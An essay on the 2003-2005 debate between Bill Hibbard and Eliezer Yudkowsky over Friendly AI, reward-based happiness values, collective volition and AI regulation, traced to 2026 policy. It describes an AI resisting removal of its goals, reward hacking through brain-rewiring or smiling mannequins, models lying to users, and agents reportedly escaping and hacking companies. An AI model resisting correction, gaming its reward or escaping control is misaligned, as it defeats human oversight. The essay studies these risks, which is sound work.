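# Bill Hibbard's critiques of Friendly AI and collective volition, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's replies

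## Two proposals for safe superintelligence in 2001

Between 2003 and 2006, Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued publicly about how to safely build machines more intelligent than people. Hibbard was a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison's Space Science and Engineering Center and the principal author of Vis5D, a program that turns weather data into 3D animations. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that aimed to build a self-improving AI and take it past the human level. SIAI's staff used "singularity" to mean the point in history when technology first produces an intelligence greater than ours. Much of the argument took place on two mailing lists, SL4, which discussed the singularity, and AGI, which discussed artificial general intelligence,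 meaning AI with the breadth of a human mind.

Each man had already published a proposal. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a three-page column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, summarized a book he was drafting. Yudkowsky (2001) presented his proposal in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (CFAI), which ran to about 280 pages. Their views were closer at this stage than their later exchanges suggest. Both expected machines to far exceed human intelligence, thought it hopeless to control such machines with rules, and wanted instead to give them good motives and no selfish ones. They differed over how to instill those motives and who should make sure that the builders did so.

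### Hibbard: human happiness as the reward

Hibbard expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil had forecast them within thirty. Hibbard thought they would develop in the servers of the internet. Because a network's value grows roughly with the square of its number of users, he expected the servers to tend toward monopoly, with one or a few very large minds in close contact with everybody. The values of those minds would therefore matter a great deal.

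The best-known safeguard at the time was the three laws for robots that Isaac Asimov formulated in his fiction in 1942. A robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm; it must obey humans, unless that breaks the first law; and it must protect itself, unless that breaks either of the others. Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous and somebody has to interpret them, which is why societies have judges. He feared "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He also thought the laws contained the same error that AI researchers had made with expert systems, programs in which engineers tried to write down intelligence as a long list of rules.

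Hibbard's alternative began with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards or punishments, and comes to favour the actions that earned rewards. Animals learn in a similar way: some things feel good to them and others bad, and they repeat the behaviour that led to the good ones. A draughts program might gain a point for each win, lose one for each defeat, and play itself thousands of times. Because the point arrives only at the end of the game, it is hard to tell which of forty moves led to a win. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It would be acute for a machine working for human happiness, since a woman's good health at sixty may owe something to advice she took at thirty.

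Hibbard's design has an order of construction. Engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Today one would call such a machine a classifier: people label several thousand photographs "smile" or "not a smile", the program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels, and it can then sort photographs that nobody has labelled. Next the engineers take the finished recognizer and hard-wire it into a more complex machine as that machine's innate emotion. The second machine gets positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are not. It goes on learning how to behave, but it does not go on learning what happiness is. (Yudkowsky's later smiley-face argument takes aim at exactly this step, and in 2004 Hibbard revised it.)

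Present happiness is a poor guide by itself. A machine that responded only to a child's facial expression would never take her to the dentist. Hibbard therefore proposed that intelligent machines also learn to predict future human happiness, in the same way that investors' programs already learned to predict securities prices, and use these predictions as emotional values. They could also use predictions of health, wealth and other measures of the quality of life.

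Hibbard saw a danger in reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because deaths can raise that number. If nine people score 8 on a happiness scale and a tenth scores 2, the average is 7.4. If the tenth person dies, the average rises to 8, and a machine built to raise it is rewarded for the death. Hibbard's model was instead a mother's love for her children, in which she values each of them and puts her energy where the need is greatest. He gave no formula for weighing one child's misery against another's contentment, but his design seems to need one, because a standard reinforcement learner needs a single number to increase.

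Love usually includes a wish to be near the loved one, and a powerful machine with that wish might not leave people alone, so Hibbard suggested rewarding the machine when people want to be with it. It would then try to attract company without forcing itself on anyone. He did not discuss the danger that this reward would also give the machine a reason to make itself addictive. Above all, he thought, the machine should have no values in its own interest. He argued that humans will not be able to follow its thinking, and so could never work out how a conflict between its interests and theirs was affecting its behaviour. He accepted that this leaves humans responsible for the machine's happiness, and hoped that a mind without ego would be happy by nature.

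Hibbard's proposal would not help if builders chose other values, so he also turned to the law. Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" had called for a ban on intelligent machines, but Hibbard thought voters would never give up the prospect of wealth without work. He expected that once they understood the issue, they would approve of a rule that intelligent machines must love all humans unconditionally. He compared this rule to safety rules for cars and household chemicals, which are popular because they make the products serve people better.

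### Yudkowsky: a goal that the AI can revise

Like Hibbard, Yudkowsky rejected Asimov's three laws. He called them a "blatantly anthropomorphic literary device", and thought that anyone planning to control an unfriendly will had already misunderstood the task, which was to create a friendly one. SIAI called the result Friendly AI. SIAI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* later defined it as AI with benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable as it improves itself.

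The words about stability are important because Yudkowsky was planning for what he called a hard takeoff, in which an AI of human level or below becomes superintelligent within days or hours. For example, a program might learn on Monday to improve its own code, use that improvement to find better ones, and be beyond anyone's understanding by Thursday. A soft takeoff would be more like the history of the car, with decades of slightly better models and time to fix faults between them. In a hard takeoff, the first machine's goals have to be right, or be able to become right without outside help.

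CFAI's design for this starts from a supergoal, which the AI pursues for its own sake. All its other goals are subgoals, desirable only because the AI predicts that they lead to the supergoal. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the supergoal is Friendliness, and a commercial AI fulfils its users' requests because it believes, with 98 per cent confidence, that doing so is Friendly. When a request turns out to be harmful, the AI can learn the exception. The design has little need for a separate reward signal, because the AI treats a failed action as evidence against its belief that the action would lead to the goal, and updates that belief. Yudkowsky thus gets most of the effect of reinforcement, which is central to Hibbard's design, from ordinary reasoning about evidence.

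An AI can correct its subgoals in this way, but not a supergoal that it regards as certain. Suppose an AI has three supergoals and its programmers try to remove the third. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three if it stops the programmers, and only two if it doesn't. The first future better serves its present goals, so it resists. Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the content of the supergoal a set of hypotheses. The AI then treats its description of Friendliness as its current best estimate of something outside itself, which the programmers know more about, and it treats what they type as evidence.

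He worked through an example in which an AI starts out 90 per cent sure that an action is Friendly. Out of 100,000 hypothetical cases, the action is good in 90,000, and the programmers say so in 72,000 of those. It is bad in the other 10,000, and they approve it by mistake in 100 of those. If the programmers approve the action, the chance that it really is Friendly becomes 72,000 out of 72,100, or 99.86 per cent. If they condemn it, the AI becomes 99.90 per cent sure that it is not Friendly. Silence raises the AI's estimate that the action is Friendly to 95.24 per cent, because programmers are more likely to speak up about a bad action. An AI that reasons like this has no motive to stop its programmers from correcting it, since a correction brings it closer to its goal.

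Yudkowsky did not think this was enough. He warned that in a system with nothing more to it, the supergoals would probably turn into stand-ins for whatever signal adjusts them. In his example, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, then finds it preparing to turn the universe into copies of him. After a patch makes the programmer's satisfaction the real goal, the AI proposes to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction and to fill whole galaxies with satisfied brain matter. Two years later, Yudkowsky used a similar example against Hibbard.

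Yudkowsky proposed a further safeguard called "causal validity semantics", based on an idea from everyday planning. Someone typing the word "friendly" who sees "frq" on the screen deletes the q, because it did not come from the plan. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to look at itself in this way, as the end of a chain that runs from the programmers' intentions through their keystrokes to its code. Anything that entered the chain by accident, such as a typing error, a bug or a programmer's false belief, is an "extraneous cause", and the AI should work out what it would have been without it. SIAI also published a shorter set of guidelines for AI projects, with CFAI as background. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003) quotes one that required an AI to "model the causal process that led to the AI's creation".

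In principle, even causal validity semantics is open to correction. If the programmers decide that it was a mistake, the AI should see their point and rebuild itself accordingly. Much therefore depends on what counts as an intention and what counts as a mistake, and Hibbard questioned both terms in 2003. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the idea was new and that its underlying principle, that effects cannot have greater validity than their causes, has no stopping point. Tracing the causes back far enough leads to chemicals, which have no purposes to inherit. He described his solution as "still very tentative".

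Yudkowsky did not want the AI to arrive at its programmers' morality. He divided the human mind into three layers. The "panhuman" layer holds the complex equipment that practically everyone shares, such as the capacity for anger or for a sense of fairness. The "gaussian" layer holds quantities that vary from person to person along a bell curve, such as the strength of a given emotion. The "personality" layer holds beliefs, memories and ideas picked up from one's surroundings. He thought a Friendly AI should ground its morality in the panhuman and gaussian layers and leave out the programmers' personalities.

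Yudkowsky imagined superimposing the minds of billions of people to get one answer from them. Selfish desires differ from person to person, so they mostly cancel out, while altruistic desires point the same way and add up. He compared the difference to that between scattered light and a laser beam. Where people still disagree about what is basically fair, the majority decides. If one child wants the whole candy bar and another wants to split it evenly, the fair division is half each, not a compromise of three quarters to one quarter. He called the result "normative altruism", meaning roughly what people's altruism would be without its errors and biases.

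Yudkowsky gave no measurements to support this attractive picture. Hibbard looked at the same inheritance and wrote that humans are "xenophobic and genocidal". According to the cancelling argument, xenophobia should cancel out because different peoples hate different foreigners, but it is hard to be confident of that without trying the procedure. A young AI could not try it, because it requires a detailed understanding of human minds in general. In the meantime, the AI was to follow a simpler rule that Yudkowsky called volitional Friendliness, which was roughly to do what people ask as long as it hurts nobody else.

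The two proposals take opposite positions on government regulation. Yudkowsky agreed with Hibbard that a ban like Joy's would fail because someone would ignore it, but he expected any regulations from Congress to be "completely unworkable". He thought legislators would choose whatever sounded unbreakable, such as Asimov's laws, and would see the features that let an AI correct its goals as loopholes. He also thought an official theory would slow the search for a better one. He allowed that a review board might do some good if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board. Otherwise he relied on informal pressure from people who understood the problem, and on the likelihood that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be best able to handle it.

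These political views fit the designs. Hibbard fixes a simple value that engineers can measure, and the machine learns what serves it. An official could at least ask what a machine is rewarded for, but if the recognizer is wrong about happiness, nothing in the machine will detect the error. Yudkowsky's AI treats its own goal as something it may have misunderstood, so it can recover from its builders' errors, but an outsider can hardly check it. Yudkowsky himself asked how anyone would verify that programmers had avoided rationalizing when they told the AI what was Friendly, and he did not believe that any law could be both enforceable in court and sufficient to guarantee a Friendly AI.

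## Hibbard's critique of the Friendly AI guidelines, May 2003

On 9 May 2003 Hibbard posted a four-point critique of SIAI's guidelines to the AGI and SL4 mailing lists. Yudkowsky answered the next day, Hibbard replied on 11 May, and other subscribers continued the argument until the end of the month. Nearly all the messages carry the same subject line, so dates are the easiest way to tell them apart.

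### Who will choose the values

Hibbard's first point was political. He expected individual researchers, many of them well-intentioned, to make the breakthroughs in AI, but thought rich organizations would end up with the results because they could read published work, hire the researchers or buy their ideas. A government might also seize the research and forbid publication, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers", not the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. Their owners would decide what to reward them for, which would be profit for a corporation and political and military power for a government. Hibbard argued that only a strong public movement could force the owners to protect everybody's interests, and that the movement would need a government agency to monitor development and enforce rules. He expected researchers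 to resist, as SL4 subscribers had when they discussed testimony before Congressman Brad Sherman's committee.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that there was "nothing to fight over". He thought our civilization would look barbaric to a later one, so nobody should lock in today's morality for the next billion years, and an AI needed the human ability to improve morally. Anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values would also know how to give it values that fairly represented the species, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would do something "small and mean" instead. People without that knowledge could not direct the AI at all, so if they fought over its values, they were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but for a different reason. He thought that with enough computing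 power, people might produce an AI by brute force without understanding it.

Yudkowsky offered little support for his claim that skill brings goodwill, which is a guess about character. A gifted team might, for example, work for a military general. His other claim is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If nobody can reliably give an AI any particular value, a law about which value to give it doesn't address the main problem.

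Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required, and rejected all six. Hibbard (2003) answered them one by one on 11 May.

| Assumption that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's reply |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". Understanding long-term effects is a key property of intelligence. |
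| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory of AI. | Power depends on hardware and on efficient algorithms, and nobody has kept important algorithms secret for long. |
| There is no hard takeoff and no "first" AI. Everyone's AI improves at about the same rate. | "Where did this come from?" His book discusses the training of young AIs and how AIs will evolve. |
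| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, and AI morality is an easy problem. | He never said that building safe AI is easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | They already regulate nuclear plants. Regulating AI won't be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe. |
| Officials can understand the features of an AI that matter to society, and conflicts of interest over those features matter more than the builders' greater competence. | An AI that maximizes profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense. One built for military victory may kill many people. |

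The reply about takeoff doesn't answer whether one AI could surpass everyone before they could react. That question mattered a great deal because Yudkowsky said he was not worried about programs incapable of rapid self-improvement, even if they had major social effects and powerful organizations owned them. He might dismiss disputes over such programs as "ordinary politics".

### Undefined terms and unguided learning

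Hibbard next complained that the guidelines rely on terms such as "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions" without a rigorous standard for any of them. A corporation could define "good" as whatever suited it and still claim to follow SIAI's recommendations.

"Yes, I know," Yudkowsky answered. "CFAI is confessedly incomplete." He said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information and computations it knew how to perform, and he found it alarming that he did not yet have the full specification. But he did not accept that better definitions would restrain a hostile corporation, because he had never meant the guidelines to make programmers act against their will. He expected it to be hard enough to explain the method to people who wanted to learn it. He feared that someone would get the definitions wrong and build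 an AI that did something they had not intended.

Hibbard thought SIAI should fix the AI's basic values rather than try to shape its reflective thought. Beyond that, he would only make sure that the AI learned accurately and that its teachers were well-adjusted people, screened like those who control major weapons. Another subscriber, Durant Schoon (2003), defended SIAI on 14 May. He argued that an AI that understands why it has its values can reconstruct them if something corrupts them, but an AI with values "carved in stone" cannot. Hibbard (2003) replied two days later that "values can only be derived from other values", so an AI must already have some value to judge whether another is good.

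Hibbard's logic is sound, but Yudkowsky had not proposed to derive values from nothing. In CFAI, as Yudkowsky put it, the AI's fundamental purpose is something it "ultimately got from humans", and its task is to find out what that purpose is. Someone who promises to carry out a will she has not read has made a definite commitment, even though she can't say what it requires. But nobody had written the AI's commitment in a form that a machine could follow. Hibbard's rule had a similar but smaller gap, since somebody must choose the experts who train the happiness recognizer, and a shop might choose experts who count every smile at the till as happiness.

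Hibbard's third point was that only a superintelligence could know most people well enough to work out what CFAI means by Friendliness. Until then, he argued, something else has to guide the AI's learning, and SIAI left that to the programmers. Yudkowsky replied that a young Friendly AI should not be acting in the world. If it had to, it might as well do what its programmer said, perhaps with the power to veto instructions, because he would trust a programmer more than an infant AI. He conceded that the theory would be unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI. Hibbard agreed that young AIs should have limited access to the world, but pointed out that an AI could not learn what most humans are like without access to large numbers of them. That difficulty looks smaller now, since language models learn a great deal about people from text before they talk to anyone.

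Hibbard's own plan was to start an AI with simple values, like a baby's. A baby loves its mother because of touch, warmth, milk and smiles, and it connects those values to a much richer understanding of her as it learns more. He expected an AI rewarded for simple measures of happiness to develop a model of long-term happiness in the same way.

### Is Bayesian reasoning enough?

Hibbard's fourth point was that Bayesian reasoning is an important part of intelligence but not enough to produce it. Bayesian reasoning means revising probabilities as evidence comes in, as CFAI's AI does when its programmers approve or condemn an action. Hibbard thought intelligence also needed sensory experience, reinforcement learning, and a simulation of the world that shows which actions led to which rewards.

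Yudkowsky took this as a claim to have found a non-Bayesian form of reasoning, which he compared to a perpetual motion machine. He held that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning. Hibbard replied, "I never said 'Non-Bayesian'", and pointed out that learning preceded reasoning in the evolution of brains. He objected instead that SIAI had put parts of a theory of intelligence into its theory of safety. For example, one guideline required an AI to model the process that created it. Hibbard thought any sufficiently intelligent mind would do that anyway, and that a mind that didn't would be lacking in intelligence rather than safety.

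Hibbard and Yudkowsky were largely addressing different questions. A rule of inference can be right for every reasoner and still give an engineer little idea how to build one. Since then, practice has moved closer to Hibbard's picture. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that companies produce modern AI through automated training that sets up to trillions of numerical weights, and that the resulting machinery is largely opaque. But this doesn't make Hibbard's safety plan work. A company can choose what to reward, but according to the same report, nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give the AI a particular goal.

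### Hard or soft takeoff

On 23 May Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was developing a system called Novamente, suggested that the key division was over how fast AI would take off. He wrote that regulation and careful peer review, the safeguards Hibbard was exploring, have time to work in a soft takeoff, while much of what SIAI said was more relevant to a hard one. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring. Hibbard (2003) quoted him at the start of a long reply three days later.

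Hibbard expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away. He saw no real progress on the grounding problem, which is how to connect symbols to experience. A machine can't reason intelligently about horses, for example, if the word has no link to how horses look, sound and smell. Once intelligent machines existed, he expected the singularity to take years or decades more, because good judgement takes experience. In *Re: making microsingularities*, Yudkowsky had earlier mocked the idea that AI would reach the human level and then stay there for fifty years. Hibbard accepted that regulation would come too late if the singularity came too fast for the public to react, a point Schoon had already made in SIAI's defence.

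Goertzel's diagnosis explains most of the quarrel over politics but less of the rest. A slow takeoff gives inspectors time, but they would still need to know what to look for. Yudkowsky's objection to relying on guidelines also applies at any takeoff speed. He had said that none he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem deeply enough to have written the same guidelines themselves.

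In the same message Hibbard gave his fullest case for regulation. He thought a ban on AI was technically impossible, and put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0". Some objected that people who evaded regulation would build AI first. He replied that they would have to hide large computers and skilled designers, while a government project could have a budget as large as America's $0.4 trillion defence budget. He answered the objection that officials could not understand the designs by citing the Manhattan Project, and said the burden of proof would lie with the designers. He said the least about countries that refused to regulate. He called this a "disturbing problem" and hoped that the number of non-democracies would keep falling.

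### One enforceable rule

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe singularity. He said no proponent of regulation had yet met this challenge.

Hibbard (2003) offered draft rules on 29 May, warning that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement. They covered any machine that learns, meaning that its responses to inputs change over time, and that can carry out N or more operations a second. Such a machine would be allowed only one initial reinforcement value, human happiness. This value was to come from a recognizer like the one in his 2001 design, trained by experts in human behaviour. He guessed N at about 10¹⁵, which would leave out most ordinary computing but still cover anything much more intelligent than a person. Harmless learning programs that needed more could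 apply for exemptions, and courts would settle disputes.

He described a strict and a less strict form of enforcement. Under the strict form, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit. It would include several competing designs, and the national academies of engineering and science would oversee their review. Because there are few chip factories, the government could require a built-in check in every chip faster than N divided by 1,000 or 10,000. If someone joined enough of these chips into a cluster working on a single problem, the chips would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Another option was to sell such chips only to certified computing centres. Police would look for outlaw projects through informers, since ambitious projects involve many people, who can fall out or be bribed. The less strict form would also license private projects,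 with inspectors inside their design teams. Treaties would ban military use of learning machines above the limit, and international inspectors would work like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Yudkowsky replied the same day that tiny mannequins would satisfy the happiness rule, an objection that later became his smiley-face argument. Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that "There is no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. In a passage that Hibbard (2003) quoted on 30 May, he added that he would prohibit Hibbard's kind of reinforcement design "if I were given to trying to pass regulations, which I'm not". Hibbard answered that such a ban would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence. On the web page that hosts his critique, Hibbard accused SIAI of contempt for the general public and compared it to the Marxists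 he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s.

Hibbard had met half of the challenge, because the hardware part of his rule is specific enough to enforce. But whether the rule would make anyone safer depends on the happiness clause, to which the mannequin objection directly applies.

### The threshold and today's rules

Hibbard's N is a rate, whereas most present thresholds for AI count the total operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has limits of both kinds. Its unit is the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

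| Limit | What it counts | Size | Compared with a machine running at Hibbard's N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's draft | Rate | 10¹⁵ per second | About one H100 |
| Draft treaty: chips outside monitored sites | Rate | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second | 16 times as fast |
| Draft treaty: training that developers must report | Total | 10²² | Reached in 116 days |
| Draft treaty: banned training | Total | 10²⁴ | Reached in 32 years |
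| EU AI Act: presumed systemic risk | Total | 10²⁵ | Reached in 317 years |

In 2001 Yudkowsky put the speed of a single chip at about a billion operations per second, so Hibbard's limit would have taken a million of them. The supercomputer that Hibbard gave as an example of where machine intelligence would first appear ran at 4 × 10¹³, a twenty-fifth of the limit. Now two H100s exceed it at 16-bit precision, and so does one of Nvidia's newer B200s. Hibbard named no precision, and an H100 is far slower at the 64-bit precision common in scientific computing. His limit for individual chips, N divided by 1,000, comes to 10¹² operations per second and would now be stricter still. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so ordinary home computers would run at 100 to 330 times that limit.

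A fixed rate limit becomes less suitable over time, but inspectors can count chips before anyone uses them. A limit on total operations targets large models more directly, but inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. To reach the EU figure in 100 days, a company would need about 1,200 H100s running at full capacity, or 2,300 at half capacity. The draft treaty uses both kinds of limit. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored site, would have to run at full capacity for two years to reach the banned total.

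### The forecasts against 2025 and 2026

Hibbard was right about ownership. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI build the leading systems in the United States, and their Chinese rivals are companies too. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so his five-billion-dollar computer would contain 160,000 of them, roughly the scale of that year's largest clusters.

The evidence favours Yudkowsky on what would go wrong. He warned in 2003 that people might brute-force AI without understanding it, and Scher and colleagues describe something close to that. They report that models lie to users and exploit unintended solutions despite their developers' best efforts. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents broke loose within OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. That did not require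 anyone to choose a wicked value. But the incident also counts against Yudkowsky's reliance in 2001 on the brightest researchers.

Hibbard predicted that, given time to react, frightened voters would reject unregulated AI as they would unregulated nuclear power. There has been time, but governments have moved slowly. The EU has its AI Act, but in April 2026 the European Commission was still consulting on how to evaluate models and enforce the rules. Uuk (2026) responded in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. That September, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed this but asked for practical solutions. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Reason's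 *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Officials are thus struggling to define what they want to regulate, as Yudkowsky had expected, and none of these measures specifies what values a company's AI must have.

Yudkowsky's view of government action has changed more than anything else in the dispute. In 2001 he called a ban on AI implausible "to the point of impossibility". He said that computing power would keep spreading until a lone hacker could build an AI, and that anyone who hoped to halt it should first try ridding the planet of nuclear weapons. In May 2006 Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether SIAI meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how anyone would enforce its design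 without governments. By 2023 Yudkowsky was calling in *Time* for a worldwide halt to large training runs. In January 2026 Brad Sherman, whose committee had come up in the 2003 exchange, held up Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Congress.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI, as SIAI is now called, proposed an international agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop work toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They answer Yudkowsky's old objection about spreading computing power by pointing out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them on machines from ASML. Hibbard had made a similar argument about chip factories in 2003. Like his draft, the agreement would monitor computing centres, protect informants, allow short-notice inspections and use the IAEA as a model. It goes further in restricting research, since better algorithms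 could make a limit on computing useless, and in allowing military strikes as a last resort.

The main difference is that Hibbard's regulators would approve a machine once its designers had shown that it had the right values. MIRI does not think anyone can judge that yet. According to Scher and colleagues, nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". Yudkowsky made the same argument to Hibbard in 2003, and MIRI now uses it to argue for government action. Yudkowsky also thought then that anyone able to build a Friendly AI would find a way to cooperate. Scher and colleagues instead describe AI companies as stuck in a race that none can safely leave on its own, and estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They concede that the political will for their agreement does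 not yet exist.

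## Hibbard's critique of collective volition, December 2005

In May 2004 Yudkowsky gave Friendly AI a new goal, which he first called collective volition and later coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Roughly, an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and would act where they agreed. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) acknowledged that SIAI had stopped relying on undefined terms such as "good" and "mistaken". He still thought that SIAI ignored politics, confused intelligence with friendliness, and failed to say what would motivate an AI before it could work out humanity's wishes, and he raised several new objections.

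### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004) starts *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would choose with such knowledge.

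CEV would do this for everyone alive, working out what they would want if they not only knew more but also thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of a hatred he wishes he didn't feel. The AI works out that Fred would be horrified by the murder if he felt less hatred, and leaves it out of his volition.

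Ideally, the AI would model each mind closely enough to guess what the person would think after fifty more years of growing up. But a model that is too detailed might itself be a person, so Yudkowsky accepted a limit on accuracy. He hoped populations would be easier to predict than individuals. For example, the AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with a proposition, without knowing whether any particular person would.

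"Coherence" is strong agreement among these extrapolated wishes. It accounts for how strongly and clearly people want something, so a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted objections to count for more than requests. If our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people destroying it. Two days after writing these rules, he demoted them to suggestions for a later system, because he feared that a built-in preference for compromise would be hard to remove.

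### The initial dynamic

Yudkowsky uses "dynamic" to mean the procedure that infers people's volition from facts about them. The programmers write only the initial dynamic, whose main task is to find out what humanity would want in its place. Humanity might want a better version of the procedure, a constitution, or no AI at all, in which case the system shuts down.

Yudkowsky preferred to call the machine a "Really Powerful Optimization Process" rather than an AI, which Hibbard took to mean that it would not be sentient. In *Collective Volition*, a message to SL4, Yudkowsky (2004) explained that the machine would treat its own decisions as an approximation to what extrapolated humankind would decide. It would not treat human wishes as an outside target to satisfy, because a machine with such a target could cheat by altering people so that they were easy to satisfy.

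Where people's wishes don't cohere, the machine leaves the matter open. If they don't cohere on anything, the result may be that humanity doesn't want anything in the required sense. Yudkowsky forbade forcing an answer. He would let the programmers try perhaps three reasonable definitions of what humanity wants, but thought anyone who needed many more was incompetent. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop the project.

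### Removing the motive to fight

Yudkowsky hoped CEV would leave careful builders with nothing to fight over. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were skilled enough to build a Friendly AI but afraid that their own mistakes would ruin the future of Islam. He then considered what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building one. They couldn't usefully tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he would refuse. They would prefer that he distrust his present opinions and extrapolate the whole world's wishes, since they expect people who know more to see the truth of Islam. He would give them the same advice, so both sides have a reason to build the same thing.

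Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether two such projects would agree. More seriously, the argument can only persuade builders who already doubt themselves and want to be fair. It gives a company that wants profit no reason to want anything else, and Hibbard was mainly worried about companies and governments. As in 2003, Yudkowsky thought it made little difference what careless builders wanted, even if they were terrorists. Hibbard found this section confused, and complained that Yudkowsky told people to ignore politics without telling them what to do instead.

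### Would the wishes converge?

A prediction is a probability distribution over possible futures, and Hibbard doubted that a single collective volition would hold across all of them. He thought this especially unlikely while the laws of physics remain unsettled.

Yudkowsky had anticipated much of this objection. He called the unpredictable part of a volition its "spread", and he wanted the AI to keep options open where the spread was large. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later restatement of the proposal, gives the example of pizza toppings. People may never agree on them, but almost nobody would want to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that and leave the toppings alone. Unsettled physics has little bearing on the wish not to be turned into paperclips.

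Hibbard's doubt becomes more troublesome if the answer depends on how the programmers extrapolate. A religious man might lose his faith if he studied history before theology, but keep it if he studied theology first, and the facts about him don't settle which order is right. Yudkowsky recognized that different starting procedures might lead to different results, each optimal by its own standard. His response was "okay. Whatever", as long as people ended up with a nice place to live. That seems too relaxed, since he proposed CEV as the way to find out what counts as nice.

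People might also agree on something unpleasant. Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that a selfish 80 per cent of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20. Arbital attributes complete incoherence to a silly definition of volition, which makes it hard to see what result could count against the idea itself. The same page warns against trying a dozen definitions until one passes, because that one would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. Nobody has run anything like the procedure, so we can only guess how far human wishes would cohere.

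### Other builders and the Davida case

Hibbard asked how a failed extrapolation would stop anyone else from building a superintelligence by another method. Yudkowsky had written that the programmers could say no at any point before the final launch and leave humanity "no worse off than before". But he also thought humanity was already in mortal danger from careless builders. Hibbard was therefore right that CEV could fail without doing harm and still leave everyone in that danger. Yudkowsky's best answer is that even slight agreement might be enough for what he called "emergency first aid", which would presumably include stopping those builders.

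Hibbard did not expect SIAI to get that far, because it was competing with Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. He predicted that if SIAI did win, the US government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or published their work. He wrote that this was "exactly what happened" to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee.

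The facts are milder, according to Wallerstein (1982) in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. In October 1977 the university applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device that Davida had invented. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret. If he disclosed its principles to anyone except federal agents, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. After protests, the office withdrew the order in June 1978. Bremer (1978), in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, enclosed a copy of what is evidently the same order. The printed text includes a warning not to take the order to mean that the government had adopted the invention or planned to.

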